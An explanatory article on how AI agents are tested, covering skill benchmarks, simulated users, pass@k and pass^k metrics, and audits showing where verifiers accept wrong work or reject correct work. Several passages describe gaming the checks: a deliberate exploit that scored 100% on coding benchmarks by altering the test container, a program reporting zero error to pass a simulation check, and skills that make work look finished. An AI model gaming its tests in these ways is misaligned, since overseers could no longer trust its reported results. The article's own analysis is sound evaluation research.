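# Deterministic verifiers and interactive deployment: what fixed tests of AI agents measure and what they miss

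## The parts of an agent test: task, executor, verifier and user

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps. It calls a tool, such as a file editor or an airline's booking system, reads the result, and chooses the next step. Companies use agents to write software, search documents and answer customers. Developers test an agent by giving it tasks whose correct results they already know and counting how many it completes. In many of these tests, a program grades the work and nobody speaks to the agent while it works. Such tests are easy to repeat and compare, but they leave out much of what happens in actual use, such as customers changing their minds, outside systems failing, and the agent's instructions going out of date.

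Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026) names the parts that most tests share. A *task* is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, and a *trial* is one attempt at it. The *final state* is what the agent leaves behind, such as files, a database or other records. The *trajectory* is the full sequence of messages and tool calls in one trial. It matters which of these last two a test examines, because an agent may tell a customer that the flight is booked when the airline's database holds no reservation.

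The model also needs a scaffold, the software that passes its tool calls to the environment and returns the results. A test score therefore reflects both the model and the scaffold. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults for agents to repair. One of them, Devstral-2, solved 63.5% of the tasks with one scaffold and 34.9% with another.

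A *verifier* turns the evidence from a trial into a verdict. A *deterministic verifier* is a program that always returns the same pass or fail for the same evidence. It may run code, compare two files or look up a row in a database. A *model judge* is a language model that grades the attempt, usually against written criteria, and it may grade the same attempt differently the second time. According to Anthropic, programs are fast and reproducible but may reject valid answers that take an unexpected form. Model judges handle open-ended work better but need calibration against human graders. Some testers read trajectories as well as verdicts. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, does so partly because a bug in a test can stop an agent that would otherwise have solved the task, in which case the pass rate alone understates the agent's ability.

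Many agents also carry *skills*, which are stored packages of instructions that an agent loads for a class of tasks. A skill is typically a text file named SKILL.md, along with any scripts and reference documents that go with it. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a skill by four components: a condition for when it applies, a policy for choosing each action, a condition for when to stop, and an interface (a name, parameters and a return value) through which an agent or another program can call it. A tool lacks most of these components because it performs one fixed operation and makes no decisions. A plan usually serves a single session, whereas a skill persists and other agents can reuse it. The model or pipeline that writes a skill is the *skill generator*, and the agent that loads the skill and attempts the task is the *executor*. If a test involves no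 skills, the executor is the agent under test.

### A document task with a hidden answer

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues built SkillGenBench, a benchmark of 187 tasks, to compare skill generators (*Skill Generation Pipelines for LLM Agents*, 2026). One task supplies a technical manual as a PDF and asks for a structured data file with the number of words and lines on each page. The executor has to use PDFPlumber, a software library for reading PDFs. One of the library's functions locates each word on the page. The seemingly equivalent method of splitting the page's text at spaces gives different word totals around punctuation and ligatures. Extracting the text with its layout preserved changes the line count. A useful skill for this task records which functions and settings to use. Without one, Zhou and colleagues report, agents commonly produce a correctly structured file with wrong counts.

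SkillGenBench grades its tasks in two ways. For some tasks, a program runs the submitted code on hidden test cases with known outputs. For others, the code produces a file or an image, which the verifier compares with a reference output. This comparison is usually mechanical, but the benchmark uses a model judge when several different outputs would be valid. The skill generator never sees the test cases or the references. Every skill goes to the same executor, with the same tools, environment and time limit, so that only the skill varies, a setup called *fixed downstream execution*.

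A test like this one is a *static test*, meaning that the executor receives the whole task at the start and nobody answers its questions. If it is unclear whether a hyphenated word counts as one word or two, the executor has to guess.

### A customer-service task with a simulated user

Customers rarely state everything they want in their first message. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) designed *τ-bench* around this. It is an *interactive test*, meaning that another party responds to what the agent does. The agent works for a fictional shop or airline. It has a written policy to follow and tools that read and change a database of customers and their orders or reservations. It talks to a *simulated user*, a second language model that plays the customer, following instructions the agent cannot see.

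In one retail task, the simulated user plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop's policy does not allow both a return and an exchange on the same order. Under the hidden instructions, if only one is possible, Davis wants whichever saves more money, and wants to know the saving either way. To succeed, the agent has to identify the customer, find the order, notice and explain the restriction, work out how much each option saves, and carry out the one Davis chooses.

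When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one the correct actions would have produced. A second check looks for required information in the agent's messages, here the two amounts. Each check yields 0 or 1, and the score is their product, so the agent must pass both checks to score 1.

This comparison works only if there is a single correct final database. Yao and colleagues therefore wrote each instruction so that only one outcome is possible under the policy, which is why Davis's instruction includes a rule for choosing between the return and the exchange. An undecided customer, who might choose either option after a good explanation, would not fit the design, because two final states would be acceptable and the verifier stores only one.

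The check also doesn't measure how the agent reached the final state. The retail policy requires the agent to get the customer's explicit confirmation before changing an order, but an agent that issues the correct return without asking leaves the same database as one that asked, and both get full marks. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this, calling a full score "necessary but not sufficient" for success. The expected answer is not always right either. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* page reports known grading or specification problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks.

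### A user who can also act

The simulated user in τ-bench can only talk, but in technical support the customer often has to do part of the work, such as restarting a phone. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) adds a telecom test in which the simulated user has 30 tools of its own for inspecting and changing a mock phone. The agent can enable roaming on the customer's account, but it has to get the user to switch off airplane mode on the handset.

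Software assembles the telecom tasks from small faults. Each fault comes with a function that creates it (turn airplane mode on), the tool calls that repair it, and an assertion about the final state (the phone has service). Combining the faults gave 2,285 tasks, of which Barres and colleagues used 114. A trial passes if the final state satisfies all the assertions, a looser requirement than matching one expected database. The framework also supports other checks, including whether the agent made particular tool calls and whether the conversation fits a plain-language description, but the telecom tasks use only assertions.

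Barres and colleagues used this design to measure how much the user adds to the difficulty. They ran the telecom tasks a second time with no user, giving the agent a written ticket and control of every tool, including those on the phone. Without the user, the success rate was 18 percentage points higher for GPT-4.1 and 25 points higher for o4-mini. The faults and the policy were the same in both conditions, so most of the gap must come from working through another party. Some of it may come from mistakes by the simulated user, but human annotators found mistakes serious enough to prevent success in only 3 of 50 telecom conversations.

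Both models date from early 2025, and scores have risen since. GPT-4.1 passed 56% of the airline tasks in the runs by Barres and colleagues. On OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* page, which compares models across commercial providers, the best airline score was 80.0% on November 20, 2026. Newer versions of the test are harder. Sierra, the company behind the series, released *τ³-Bench* in March 2026, adding voice calls and a banking test in which the agent must find the relevant rules among 698 documents. The banking verifier still checks changes to a simulated database. The best model passed about 25% of the banking tasks at release, and the top score on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* leaderboard is now 51.3%.

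### Three senses of "deterministic"

A test as a whole is repeatable only if its verifier, environment and agent are all deterministic. A deterministic environment always responds the same way to the same action in the same situation, and a deterministic agent always does the same thing when it has the same information. Each of the three can be deterministic without the others, and in τ-bench only the verifier is.

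Part of the test's environment is predictable, since a given tool call always changes the database in the same way. But the environment also includes the simulated user, which Yao and colleagues ran at a temperature of 1. Temperature controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of words, and at 1 the simulated user can give different answers to the same question from the agent. They ran the agent at temperature 0, where a model should always choose the most probable next word and so give the same output for the same input.

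An agent's score can vary between identical runs, even at temperature 0. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 trajectories by running each of twelve combinations of model, scaffold and temperature ten times on all 500 tasks. At temperature 0, with nothing changed between runs, the model Qwen3-32B solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks with one of the scaffolds. Rounding in the arithmetic, parallel computation and the way servers group requests can each change which word the model picks. Trajectories often diverged within the first few percent of their length, and because a model reads everything so far before each step, a small early difference could lead to a different way of solving the problem. The gap between a combination's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. An improvement of two or three points in a single run may therefore be due to chance, however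 reliable the verifier is.

### Counting repeated attempts

Because results vary, testers repeat each task and report one of two measures. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. *Pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed. If every attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

If an agent has a probability p = 0.5 of succeeding on each of three independent attempts, its pass@3, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, is 1 − 0.125 = 0.875. Its pass^3, the chance that all three succeed, is 0.125. Whether the agent looks dependable or unreliable therefore depends on the measure.

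Testers do not know p and have to estimate from a limited number of trials. Suppose that an agent makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed. The estimate of pass^k for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The formula gives the share of all possible groups of k trials in which every trial succeeded. The benchmark's score is the average over its tasks. For pass@k the corresponding estimate is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

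The simpler method of raising the observed success rate to the power k overestimates pass^k on average. For an agent with p = 0.5, the true pass^2 is 0.25. Over many repetitions of an experiment with four attempts, the simpler method averages 0.3125, while the formula above averages 0.25.

Agents with the same average score can also differ in how their successes are spread across tasks. An agent with an even chance on every task and an agent that always solves half of the tasks and never the rest both have a pass@1 of 50%, but their pass^3 scores are 12.5% and 50% respectively. Real agents fall somewhere in between. Bjarnason and colleagues tested the model DeepSWE-preview with one scaffold and found a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. This agent solved some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever. If it had had the same 34.4% chance on every task, its pass@5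 would have been about 88% and its pass^5 about 0.5%.

SkillGenBench reports pass@3 and τ-bench reports pass^k, and each metric suits its benchmark's purpose. Pass@k makes sense when a failed attempt does little harm and someone can recognise the successful one. On the PDF task, the verifier uses a hidden answer to recognise the successful attempt; a person without that answer would have three files and no way to tell which was correct. In customer service, the first attempt has already changed the customer's order, and a later success does not undo that change.

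τ-bench has a user, though one whose wishes are settled in advance. SkillGenBench has none, and Zhou and colleagues name this and two other omissions in their section on limitations. Deterministic verifiers and fixed downstream execution are useful for isolating skill generation, they write, but under-represent settings where agents can "negotiate with users, call external services interactively, or revise skills after deployment".

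## Holding execution fixed to measure skill generation

Zhou and colleagues accepted these omissions so that they could answer the narrow question of which methods of generating skills produce useful ones. Developers of skill generators usually test them with their own executor, retrieval method and environment. If one such system outperforms another, it may have better skills or a better agent. Keeping downstream execution fixed rules out a better agent as the explanation.

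### From source material to a score

Each task starts from source material that contains a procedure. Going by the published percentages, 123 of the 187 tasks use a code repository and 64 use long documents. Repositories rarely spell a procedure out, so the generator has to work it out from scripts, configuration files and the code's structure. In one task, the agent has to produce a landscape photograph in the style of an anime film using the AnimeGANv3 library. The library stores colours in the order blue, green, red instead of the usual red, green, blue, and an agent that misses this produces an image with its warm and cool tones swapped. In manuals, specifications and technical reports, the rules are stated but scattered across many pages.

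The generator works in one of two settings. In *task-conditioned* generation, it sees the source material and the task, and writes a skill for that task. In *task-agnostic* generation, it sees only the source material and writes a library of skills before anyone reveals the tasks.

Zhou and colleagues compared five generators. With Naive Prompt, a model writes the skill in one pass. The SkillNet and Skill Seekers toolkits convert repositories and documents into skills. SkillCreator, from Anthropic, drafts a skill, evaluates it and refines it. EvoSkill also receives trajectories from earlier attempts made without generated skills. Each generator ran with six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, for a total of 30 combinations.

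A single executor, the model MiniMax-2.5, then attempted the tasks with each combination's skills. It had 30 minutes per task, and its prompt required it to use a skill at least once before writing any code. The score is pass@3 on the hidden tests. For comparison, the executor attempted every task without a skill.

| Generator | Repository tasks, average | Document tasks, average | Models (of 6) with which it beat no skill: repositories / documents |
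|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 13.8% | 23.4% | – |
| Naive Prompt | 12.2% | 21.9% | 2 / 1 |
| EvoSkill | 10.8% | 23.2% | 2 / 3 |
| SkillNet | 12.5% | 21.4% | 2 / 1 |
| SkillCreator | 12.2% | 22.9% | 3 / 2 |
| Skill Seekers | 14.4% | 25.0% | 4 / 3 |

Most of the generated skills did not help. Across the 60 scores (30 combinations, each with two kinds of source), the skills beat the no-skill baseline 23 times, tied it 8 times and fell below it 29 times. Skill Seekers had the best averages, but they exceeded the baseline by fewer than two tasks out of 187. Zhou and colleagues found that skills typically did harm when they described an interface wrongly, left out steps or contained false assumptions that displaced what the executor already knew. Task-agnostic skills, tested on repository tasks with two of the models, generally did worse than task-conditioned ones.

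The differences between generators are also small compared with chance variation. Zhou and colleagues resampled the tasks 2,000 times and obtained 95% confidence intervals of about ±5 percentage points around each overall score, too wide to separate most pairs of methods. Because every skill is tested on the same tasks, a task-by-task comparison could detect somewhat smaller differences, but it could not reliably detect a lead of one or two tasks. The choice of model sometimes mattered more. EvoSkill solved 10.2% of all tasks with Kimi K2.5 and 20.3% with GPT-5, with confidence intervals that do not overlap.

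These results may not extend to other skill generators or benchmarks. *SkillGen* (2026) reports that skills from another generator, tested on different benchmarks, improved performance in 50 of 80 combinations of test and model, left it unchanged in 25 and lowered it in 5.

### Skills written by people

SkillGenBench has no condition with skills written by experts. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) supply that comparison in *SkillsBench*. The current version of the benchmark has 87 tasks from areas such as natural science, finance and software engineering, each with curated skills that contributors wrote or selected. They ran 18 combinations of model and scaffold on every task, three times with the skills and three times without, and averaged the scores.

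Curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points. The largest gains came where a skill supplied a specialist method. In one task, agents had to identify which river stations were at risk of flooding. Without the skill, they improvised thresholds and passed 1.9% of the time. With the skill, which gave the statistical distribution that the US Geological Survey uses for floods and the functions for fitting it, they passed 68.5% of the time.

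On three of the combinations, Li and colleagues also had the agent write its own skills in one session and use them in another. These self-generated skills lowered the pass rate below the no-skill baseline by 8.1 to 11.5 points, while curated skills raised it by 18.2 to 24.8 points on the same combinations. (An earlier version of the benchmark put the self-generated loss at only 1.3 points, a figure that other papers still repeat.)

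Bad advice is only one of several causes of the loss. In 10 of 12 trajectories that Li and colleagues audited from two of the scaffolds, the agent never opened or mentioned the skills it had been given. With the remaining scaffold, writing the skill sometimes used up the attempt before the agent had produced an answer. In other cases the agent followed a bad skill. One self-generated skill stated that the coordinates in a 3D scan were in millimetres, and the agent submitted a mass wrong by a factor of a thousand. Ten days after the runs, the maintainers changed the verifier to accept the millimetre reading as well. A person who had commissioned the work could easily have clarified the units.

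The average gain from curated skills also depends on how Li and colleagues chose the tasks and skills. Reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and the skills came from the top quarter by the benchmark's own quality score. Li and colleagues call this an optimistic scenario. The 16.6-point gain is therefore an estimate for good skills on tasks that suit them, and an average user with an average skill should expect less.

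### What isolation proves

Both benchmarks rely on the same argument:

1. Whether an attempt passes depends on the skill, the executor, the environment (including any user), the verifier and chance.
2. The test uses the same executor, environment and verifier for every skill.
3. The test includes enough tasks and attempts to average out chance.
4. Therefore, a difference in pass rate between two skills comes from the skills.

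This argument is valid and a good reason to design a test around it. In SkillsBench, Claude Opus 4.7 with curated skills passed 61.2% of attempts in one scaffold and 53.1% in another. That 8-point gap is more than twice the 3.6-point gap between the best and worst generators' averages in SkillGenBench, which is the same for both kinds of source. If each developer had used a different scaffold, the effect of the scaffolds could have hidden any difference between the generators.

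A fixed executor also helps to trace failures. If an executor solves a task without a skill and repeatedly fails it with one, the skill is the most likely cause. Zhou and colleagues sorted the failed answers by cause and found that the causes differed by the kind of source. Missing dependencies and other runtime errors made up 53% of failures on repository tasks, while errors of interface or format made up 85% of failures on tasks from software documentation. A developer can act on findings like these, but can learn little from a failure that might have come from the skill, the search method or the agent.

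Reading a skill is a poor substitute for running it. Zhou and colleagues scored every skill for features such as complete procedures and clear interfaces, and Skill Seekers, the generator with the best pass rates, scored lowest. In *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed GPT-5.4 pairs of skills and asked which would work better. It chose correctly 46.4% of the time, which is close to chance. Its accuracy rose to 73.8% when it had criteria the researchers had derived from execution results.

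In practice the conditions are hard to meet. Li and colleagues' self-generated runs broke the second, because the agent could write a skill and use it in the same sandbox and the same attempt. The environment can also contain skills the testers didn't intend to include. Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, audited SkillsBench and found that one scaffold, OpenHands, added 48 built-in skills in 155 of the 184 with-skill trajectories they examined. They also calculated that three attempts per condition are enough to detect harm to an individual task only if the loss exceeds roughly 24 to 30 points. A list of tasks that skills appeared to harm is therefore mostly unreliable, although their analysis of held-out attempts confirms that some of the harm is real.

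### The premise that deployment adds

P(s, e) is the pass rate of skill s under conditions e, which cover the executor, the environment and the verifier. The test measures P(A, e₀) − P(B, e₀), the difference between skills A and B under one set of conditions, e₀. Someone choosing a skill for actual use wants to know P(A, e₁) − P(B, e₁), the difference under their own conditions, e₁. Inferring the second difference from the first requires assuming that the skills do not interact with whatever the test held fixed. If the aim is only to choose the better skill, it is enough to assume that the difference keeps the same sign, even if its size changes.

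Researchers have tested this premise for executors, with mixed results. Huang and colleagues gave six models the same skill for editing spreadsheets, which raised their scores by 1.8 to 9.5 points. They also had five models write skills for each of the six executors. In the spreadsheet tests, four of the five writers ranked first for at least one executor. Part of that variation is chance, and part arises because each skill drew on the executor's own past attempts, so the skills differed between executors. Still, a ranking of skill writers under one executor would have poorly predicted their rankings under the others.

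Other evidence is more favourable. *SkillEval* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the SkillsBench results to check whether skills help 18 executors most on the same tasks. For pairs of tasks with clearly different gains, the order matched between two executors 72.4% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. For the least similar pair of executors, it matched only 38.5% of the time. Each task has one set of skills, so these results don't show whether the same skill would work best for different executors on a given task. *AgentAssemble* (2026) comes closer to testing this, with a skill for assembling 3D objects that was refined using one model, gpt-6.1-sol, and then tested with four. The gains were similar in size under all four, and the pass rate of the strongest, gpt-6-astra, rose from 43.3% to 71.7%.

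The executor's performance also depends on how it obtains the skill. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, ran SkillsBench tasks with curated skills under increasingly realistic conditions. Performance dropped substantially when agents had to decide whether to load a skill, and when they had to pick it out from among unrelated ones. SkillGenBench instructs the executor to use a skill, so it doesn't test whether the executor would choose to load one.

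None of these experiments varied whether a user was there to answer questions. An example with invented numbers shows how a user's presence could reverse a ranking. Suppose an executor faces 100 office tasks and completes 80% of those it understands correctly. Sixty are clear. The other 40 have two possible readings, and the more common one is right 60% of the time. Skill A contains an instruction to take the more common reading and continue, while Skill B contains one to stop and ask.

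Both skills complete 48 of the 60 clear tasks. On the ambiguous tasks, skill A adds 40 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 19.2 successes, for a total of 67.2. If nobody answers its questions, skill B adds none, because the executor is still waiting when time runs out, and its total is 48. If a user answers every question correctly, skill B adds 40 × 0.8 = 32 successes, for a total of 80. Skill A's total is therefore 19.2 higher than skill B's in the static test but 12.8 lower with a user who answers every question correctly. If users answer a share q of the questions, skill B's total is 48 + 32q, so it is the better choice when q is above 0.6.

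A careful author could add a fallback to skill B, so that the executor takes the more common reading if it gets no answer. The two skills would then tie at 67.2 in the static test. Asking would no longer lower the score, but it would not raise it either, so a developer who kept only changes that raised the score would have no reason to keep the instruction to ask.

### Tasks that never enter the benchmark

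Skills A and B would probably tie on SkillGenBench too, but here because the benchmark would exclude the 40 ambiguous tasks. Zhou and colleagues generated candidate tasks automatically and sent back those that a strong model solved too often, whether from memory or with the source material. They also required each task to be solvable with a reference skill refined using feedback from the test cases. Human reviewers then inspected 678 candidates and kept 187 (27.6%).

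A task had to be moderately difficult, clearly specified and possible to evaluate quantitatively, with good test cases that covered normal and unusual inputs. Reviewers rejected tasks that were ambiguous or underspecified, contained conflicting requirements, or called for open-ended subjective judgement. They sent fixable tasks back for revision and discarded the rest. Zhou and colleagues do not say how many tasks failed because of ambiguity or any other single criterion.

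Revision could also remove the part of a task that involved another person. The prompt for repairing tasks discourages long sentences as expected outputs, because comparing them word for word would test phrasing instead of knowledge. One of its examples replaces the message "You are eligible!" with a true-or-false field and a short action code. The repaired task still tests whether the agent applied the eligibility rule correctly, but no longer tests whether it can explain the decision to an applicant or respond when the applicant disputes it.

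Each of these choices is reasonable when a program does the grading, since an ambiguous task raises the same difficulty as the undecided customer in τ-bench. But asking a question is most useful on ambiguous tasks, so adding a user to the benchmark would not show how much a skill gains from the user's answers unless such tasks were also restored.

SkillsBench has a stricter rule that requires a deterministic verifier for every task and excludes model judges. *SkillsBench Review*, a critique published on Substack, argues that this rule shuts out much of the work that professionals do, including negotiation and judgement under uncertainty. A lawyer could not contribute a task on whether a non-compete clause is enforceable, because no short program can check the answer. The version under review had two healthcare tasks and no legal ones, although the contributor guide listed both fields as priorities.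 The review also blames the reward for contributors, co-authorship of the paper, which means more to academics than to practising lawyers or doctors. The shortage of legal tasks therefore can't be attributed to the verifier rule alone.

The reviewers also question how closely the skills match their tasks. Li and colleagues require skills to apply to a whole class of problems and check them for leaked answers, but the reviewers found that task authors had submitted the skills themselves, and that one skill for comparing investment filings included a script for exactly the two quarters in the task. The reviewers propose that one person write the task and another, who has seen only a general description of the work, write the skill. This would test reuse more directly and would work with both a fixed executor and a deterministic verifier.

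SkillGenBench grades less strictly. It occasionally uses a model judge, and it can also score outputs by pixel similarity or similarity of meaning. It can therefore include some tasks with several acceptable results, such as transferring the style of a painting to a photograph. More outputs can pass under these methods, but the executor still works from a complete set of instructions, and nobody responds to a draft.

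### One success in three attempts

Using pass@3 adds another gap between the test and actual use, where a user may get only one attempt. Skill Seekers averages 14.4% on repository tasks under pass@3, but its single-attempt success rate could be anywhere from about 5%, if every task had the same chance of success, to 14.4%, if the executor solved the same tasks every time. The no-skill baseline is also scored with pass@3, so the comparison is fair, but both scores may be higher than the single-attempt rates.

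Pass@3 can also change which skill ranks first. Suppose one skill gives the executor a 30% chance of solving any task on each attempt, while another lets it solve half the tasks every time and the rest never. The first skill scores higher on pass@3, at 1 − 0.7³ = 65.7% against 50%, but lower on a single attempt, at 30% against 50%. SkillsBench avoids this problem by averaging its three attempts.

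### Fixed conditions that include a user

Isolating the effect of a skill requires only that every skill be tested under the same conditions, which can include a simulated user with fixed instructions. *Progressive Agent Skill Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares skill generators in this way, using GPT-4o as the fixed executor and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to check whether the skills transfer. Its tests include CL-Bench, where the agent has to apply material from a long context, and the conversational τ²-bench. According to the paper's abstract, the new generator beat the strongest existing one by 3.3 points on CL-Bench and 6.7 points on τ²-bench. The comparison isolates the skill as well as a static test would, but its ranking depends on both the simulated user and the executor.

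## What a deterministic verdict does and does not establish

Testing two skills under the same conditions makes their pass rates comparable, but the comparison also depends on whether the verdicts are right. A deterministic verifier guarantees only *repeatability*, the same verdict for the same evidence. *Correctness* means the verdict matches what the task required, and *coverage* means the evidence contains what matters. Suppose a client asks for a sales report, and the verifier passes any attempt that leaves a file called report.csv. Its verdicts are repeatable but often incorrect, because the figures may be wrong. A stricter program could check the figures, but no program that reads only the file can check whether the agent warned the client about a missing month of data, because the warning would be in the conversation.

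*False acceptance* means passing an attempt that did not do what the task required, and *false rejection* means failing one that did. A *near-miss* is an attempt that is almost correct, such as a booking with the right flights but one bag too many.

### Testing verifiers with known answers

A verifier's code and leaderboard don't show how often it errs. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Veritas* by giving official verifiers attempts already known to be correct or incorrect. Where a benchmark supplies its reference solution as a list of actions, they used that solution as one attempt and mechanically derived the others from it. The reference should pass, and an attempt that does nothing should fail. Removing one step, or changing one argument to a neighbouring value, produces a near-miss, which should fail. Adding a harmless action, such as an extra look-up, produces an equivalent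 solution, which should pass. Whenever a verdict differed from the expected one, they decided by hand whether the attempt or the verifier was at fault.

They applied this method to 146 airline and banking tasks from τ²-bench. On 89 tasks, the verifier judged every attempt correctly. On another 33, it rejected the attempt that did nothing but accepted at least one near-miss. In this group, it caught an average of 53% of a task's near-misses. On the remaining 24, all airline tasks, the attempt that did nothing passed the database comparison. No verifier rejected an equivalent solution.

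The audit also found defects in other benchmarks. The table counts only defects confirmed by an executed attempt. Except for Agents' Last Exam, it includes only tasks whose reference solution worked in the auditors' environment.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Tasks with a confirmed defect |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 146 | 57 (33 accept a near-miss; on 24 the database comparison passes inaction) |
| DeepSWE | 106 | 36 give full marks to the reference solution with one block of changes removed |
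| Agents' Last Exam | 82 | 27 accept a wrong attempt or reject a correct one |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 33 | 6 accept a defective output |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 39 | 3 accept a defective output |

Zhang and colleagues report that DeepSWE, a set of programming tasks and not the model of similar name, had the best official verifiers in the audit. They count any solution with a missing block as incomplete, but some of the missing blocks may not have mattered. In a parallel test that removed single lines, at least 18 of the 50 affected tasks had lost only a comment or documentation.

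A language model read the evaluators' code for Agents' Last Exam and proposed 723 defects. Of these, 158 remained after checks that the cited code existed and a second model's attempt to refute them. The researchers ran counterexamples for 70 and confirmed 36, while 31 tests were inconclusive because the reference solution did not get full marks. In one confirmed case, the task was to assign transactions to customers, but the evaluator compared five totals and gave full marks to an attempt that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer".

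These counts show how many tasks have a hole, but most of the attempts that exposed the holes were artificial. The audit did not measure how often real agents make such attempts, so it does not establish how much the holes inflate published scores. Zhang and colleagues cite a deliberate exploit that scored 100% on three coding benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, without solving any tasks. The verifiers ran their tests inside a container that the agent or its code could alter, and accepted the output as valid.

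### Tasks in which the records should not change

In the 24 airline tasks, the reference solution makes no change to the database. This is the right outcome when, for example, a customer demands a cancellation that the airline's policy forbids. An agent that does nothing also leaves the database unchanged, and it gets full marks on 23 of these tasks. None of the 24 checks which tools the agent called, and only the remaining one requires particular information in the agent's messages.

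An agent that explains the rule and suggests a permitted alternative therefore gets the same score as one that refuses without a reason, one that falsely says the cancellation has gone through, and one that never replies. Only an agent that changes the records fails. The tasks usefully measure whether the agent resists pressure to break the policy, but they don't distinguish a good refusal from a bad one, because the database comparison does not cover the conversation.

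An agent that did nothing would pass 23 of the 146 tasks, or about 16%. Scoring by pass^k would not lower that figure, because doing nothing passes those 23 tasks every time.

Checking the agent's messages would help, but τ²-bench's existing check looks for exact strings. That works for a refund amount but not for an explanation, which an agent can word in many ways. The benchmark also has a plain-language check of the conversation, which needs a model judge, but it does not count towards any task's score.

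### How wrong verdicts affect a comparison

Let p be the share of attempts that truly succeed, r the share of successful attempts that the verifier rejects, and a the share of failed attempts that it accepts. The measured pass rate is

p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a.

If r and a are the same for skills A and B, the measured difference between them is

(p_A − p_B)(1 − r − a).

Errors then shrink the difference without changing its sign. With r = 0.2 and a = 0.1, a true lead of 10 percentage points appears as 7. This shrinkage matters in a benchmark like SkillGenBench, where the generators' averages were already close. Extra attempts reduce random variation but do not restore the missing three points.

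If the verifier's error rates differ between the skills, the ranking can reverse. Suppose skill A actually succeeds 60% of the time and fails in obvious ways, so the verifier catches every failure. Skill B succeeds 55% of the time, but the verifier accepts 40% of its failures because many are near-misses. With no false rejections, skill A scores 60% and skill B scores 55 + 0.4 × 45 = 73%. A skill that teaches an agent to make its work look finished could raise its score this way, even with a fixed executor.

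### Why verifiers reject valid work

In Zhang and colleagues' audit, official verifiers were more often too lenient than too strict. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, found the opposite in their own benchmark, whose 23 tasks ask agents to revive old software or to write engineering and business programs from a specification. They logged 28 defects in their hidden verifiers, 24 of which rejected correct work and 2 of which accepted incorrect work. In all but one case they had first blamed the model.

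In one task, three models produced identical foreign-currency figures that contradicted the reference answer, which included a scale factor that the specification never defined. Liu and colleagues also solved each case using the method the specification prescribed and found that it could not meet four of the tolerances.

The two projects probably differ in part because they looked for different things. When a strong model fails, its developers have a reason to inspect the verifier, but a wrong pass rarely draws attention. Zhang and colleagues constructed deliberately wrong attempts, so they could find false acceptances that nobody had noticed. The other project had two false acceptances, one of them serious. A 134-line program got full marks on a fluid-simulation task by evaluating formulas printed in the specification. The verifier was supposed to check a measure of the solution's error,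 but it relied on the value the program reported, which was always zero.

Some SWE-bench tests are similarly strict. Zhang and colleagues recount that 93 developers screened 1,699 of the benchmark's tasks and flagged 61.1% because their tests could reject valid solutions. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks that passed this screening, yet a year later other researchers found that 26 of the 500 had tests that accepted wrong solutions.

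Hand-checking at this scale takes a lot of work, so developers would like models to write the verifiers. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write verifiers for 222 tasks, giving them only the instructions and environment an agent would get. They ran the verifiers on 4,993 hidden attempts, including valid alternatives, ordinary mistakes and deliberate attacks on the verifier. Depending on the model, the verifiers accepted between 21.1% and 70.2% of valid attempts and rejected between 79.2% and 96.3% of invalid ones. GPT-6 Astra's verifiers were the best overall, accepting 67.4% of valid attempts and rejecting 94.6% of invalid ones. At these rates, 1 − r − a is 0.62, so a true lead of 10 points would appear as about 6 if real attempts resembled the hidden ones.

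Most false rejections of valid attempts came from verifiers that rejected every attempt at their task. Among nine models with detailed records, such verifiers accounted for 87.9% to 96.0% of false rejections. Because these verifiers also reject every attack, a low rate of false acceptance is little evidence of quality unless someone has also tested the verifier on valid work.

Yin and colleagues read 16 faulty verifiers to see what had gone wrong. Each contained a condition that the task did not impose:

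- A verifier for a bank task listed the tools an agent could use but omitted a permitted look-up of the customer's past disputes. It rejected all nine valid attempts.
- A verifier for a shop task identified office items by keyword and left out headphones, so it miscounted the items and also rejected all nine.

The models had tested their draft verifiers. For eight, they tried only solutions that the mistaken condition already allowed. For the other eight, they never got a correct solution to pass and submitted the verifier anyway. Yin and colleagues chose these cases to explain known failures, so the cases do not show how common each mistake is.

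Sometimes the model writing the verifier lacks a rule that the agent has. In one of Zhang and colleagues' airline examples, a silver member buys a basic-economy ticket and wants all her free baggage. Claude Code wrote the verifier without the airline's policy and assumed that basic economy includes no free bags, so the verifier rejected a correct booking with one free bag. When Claude Code could search a library of airline rules, it found that the allowance depends on membership, and its new verifier accepted the booking.

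Verifiers accepted valid attempts least often on the tasks that most resemble customer service. Averaged over the models in VerifierBench, they accepted 79.2% of valid attempts when the task was to make the right tool calls, but only 27.7% when they had to judge an agent's interactions or the resulting state. Agents can reach a correct state in many ways, and a negotiation may have several acceptable settlements.

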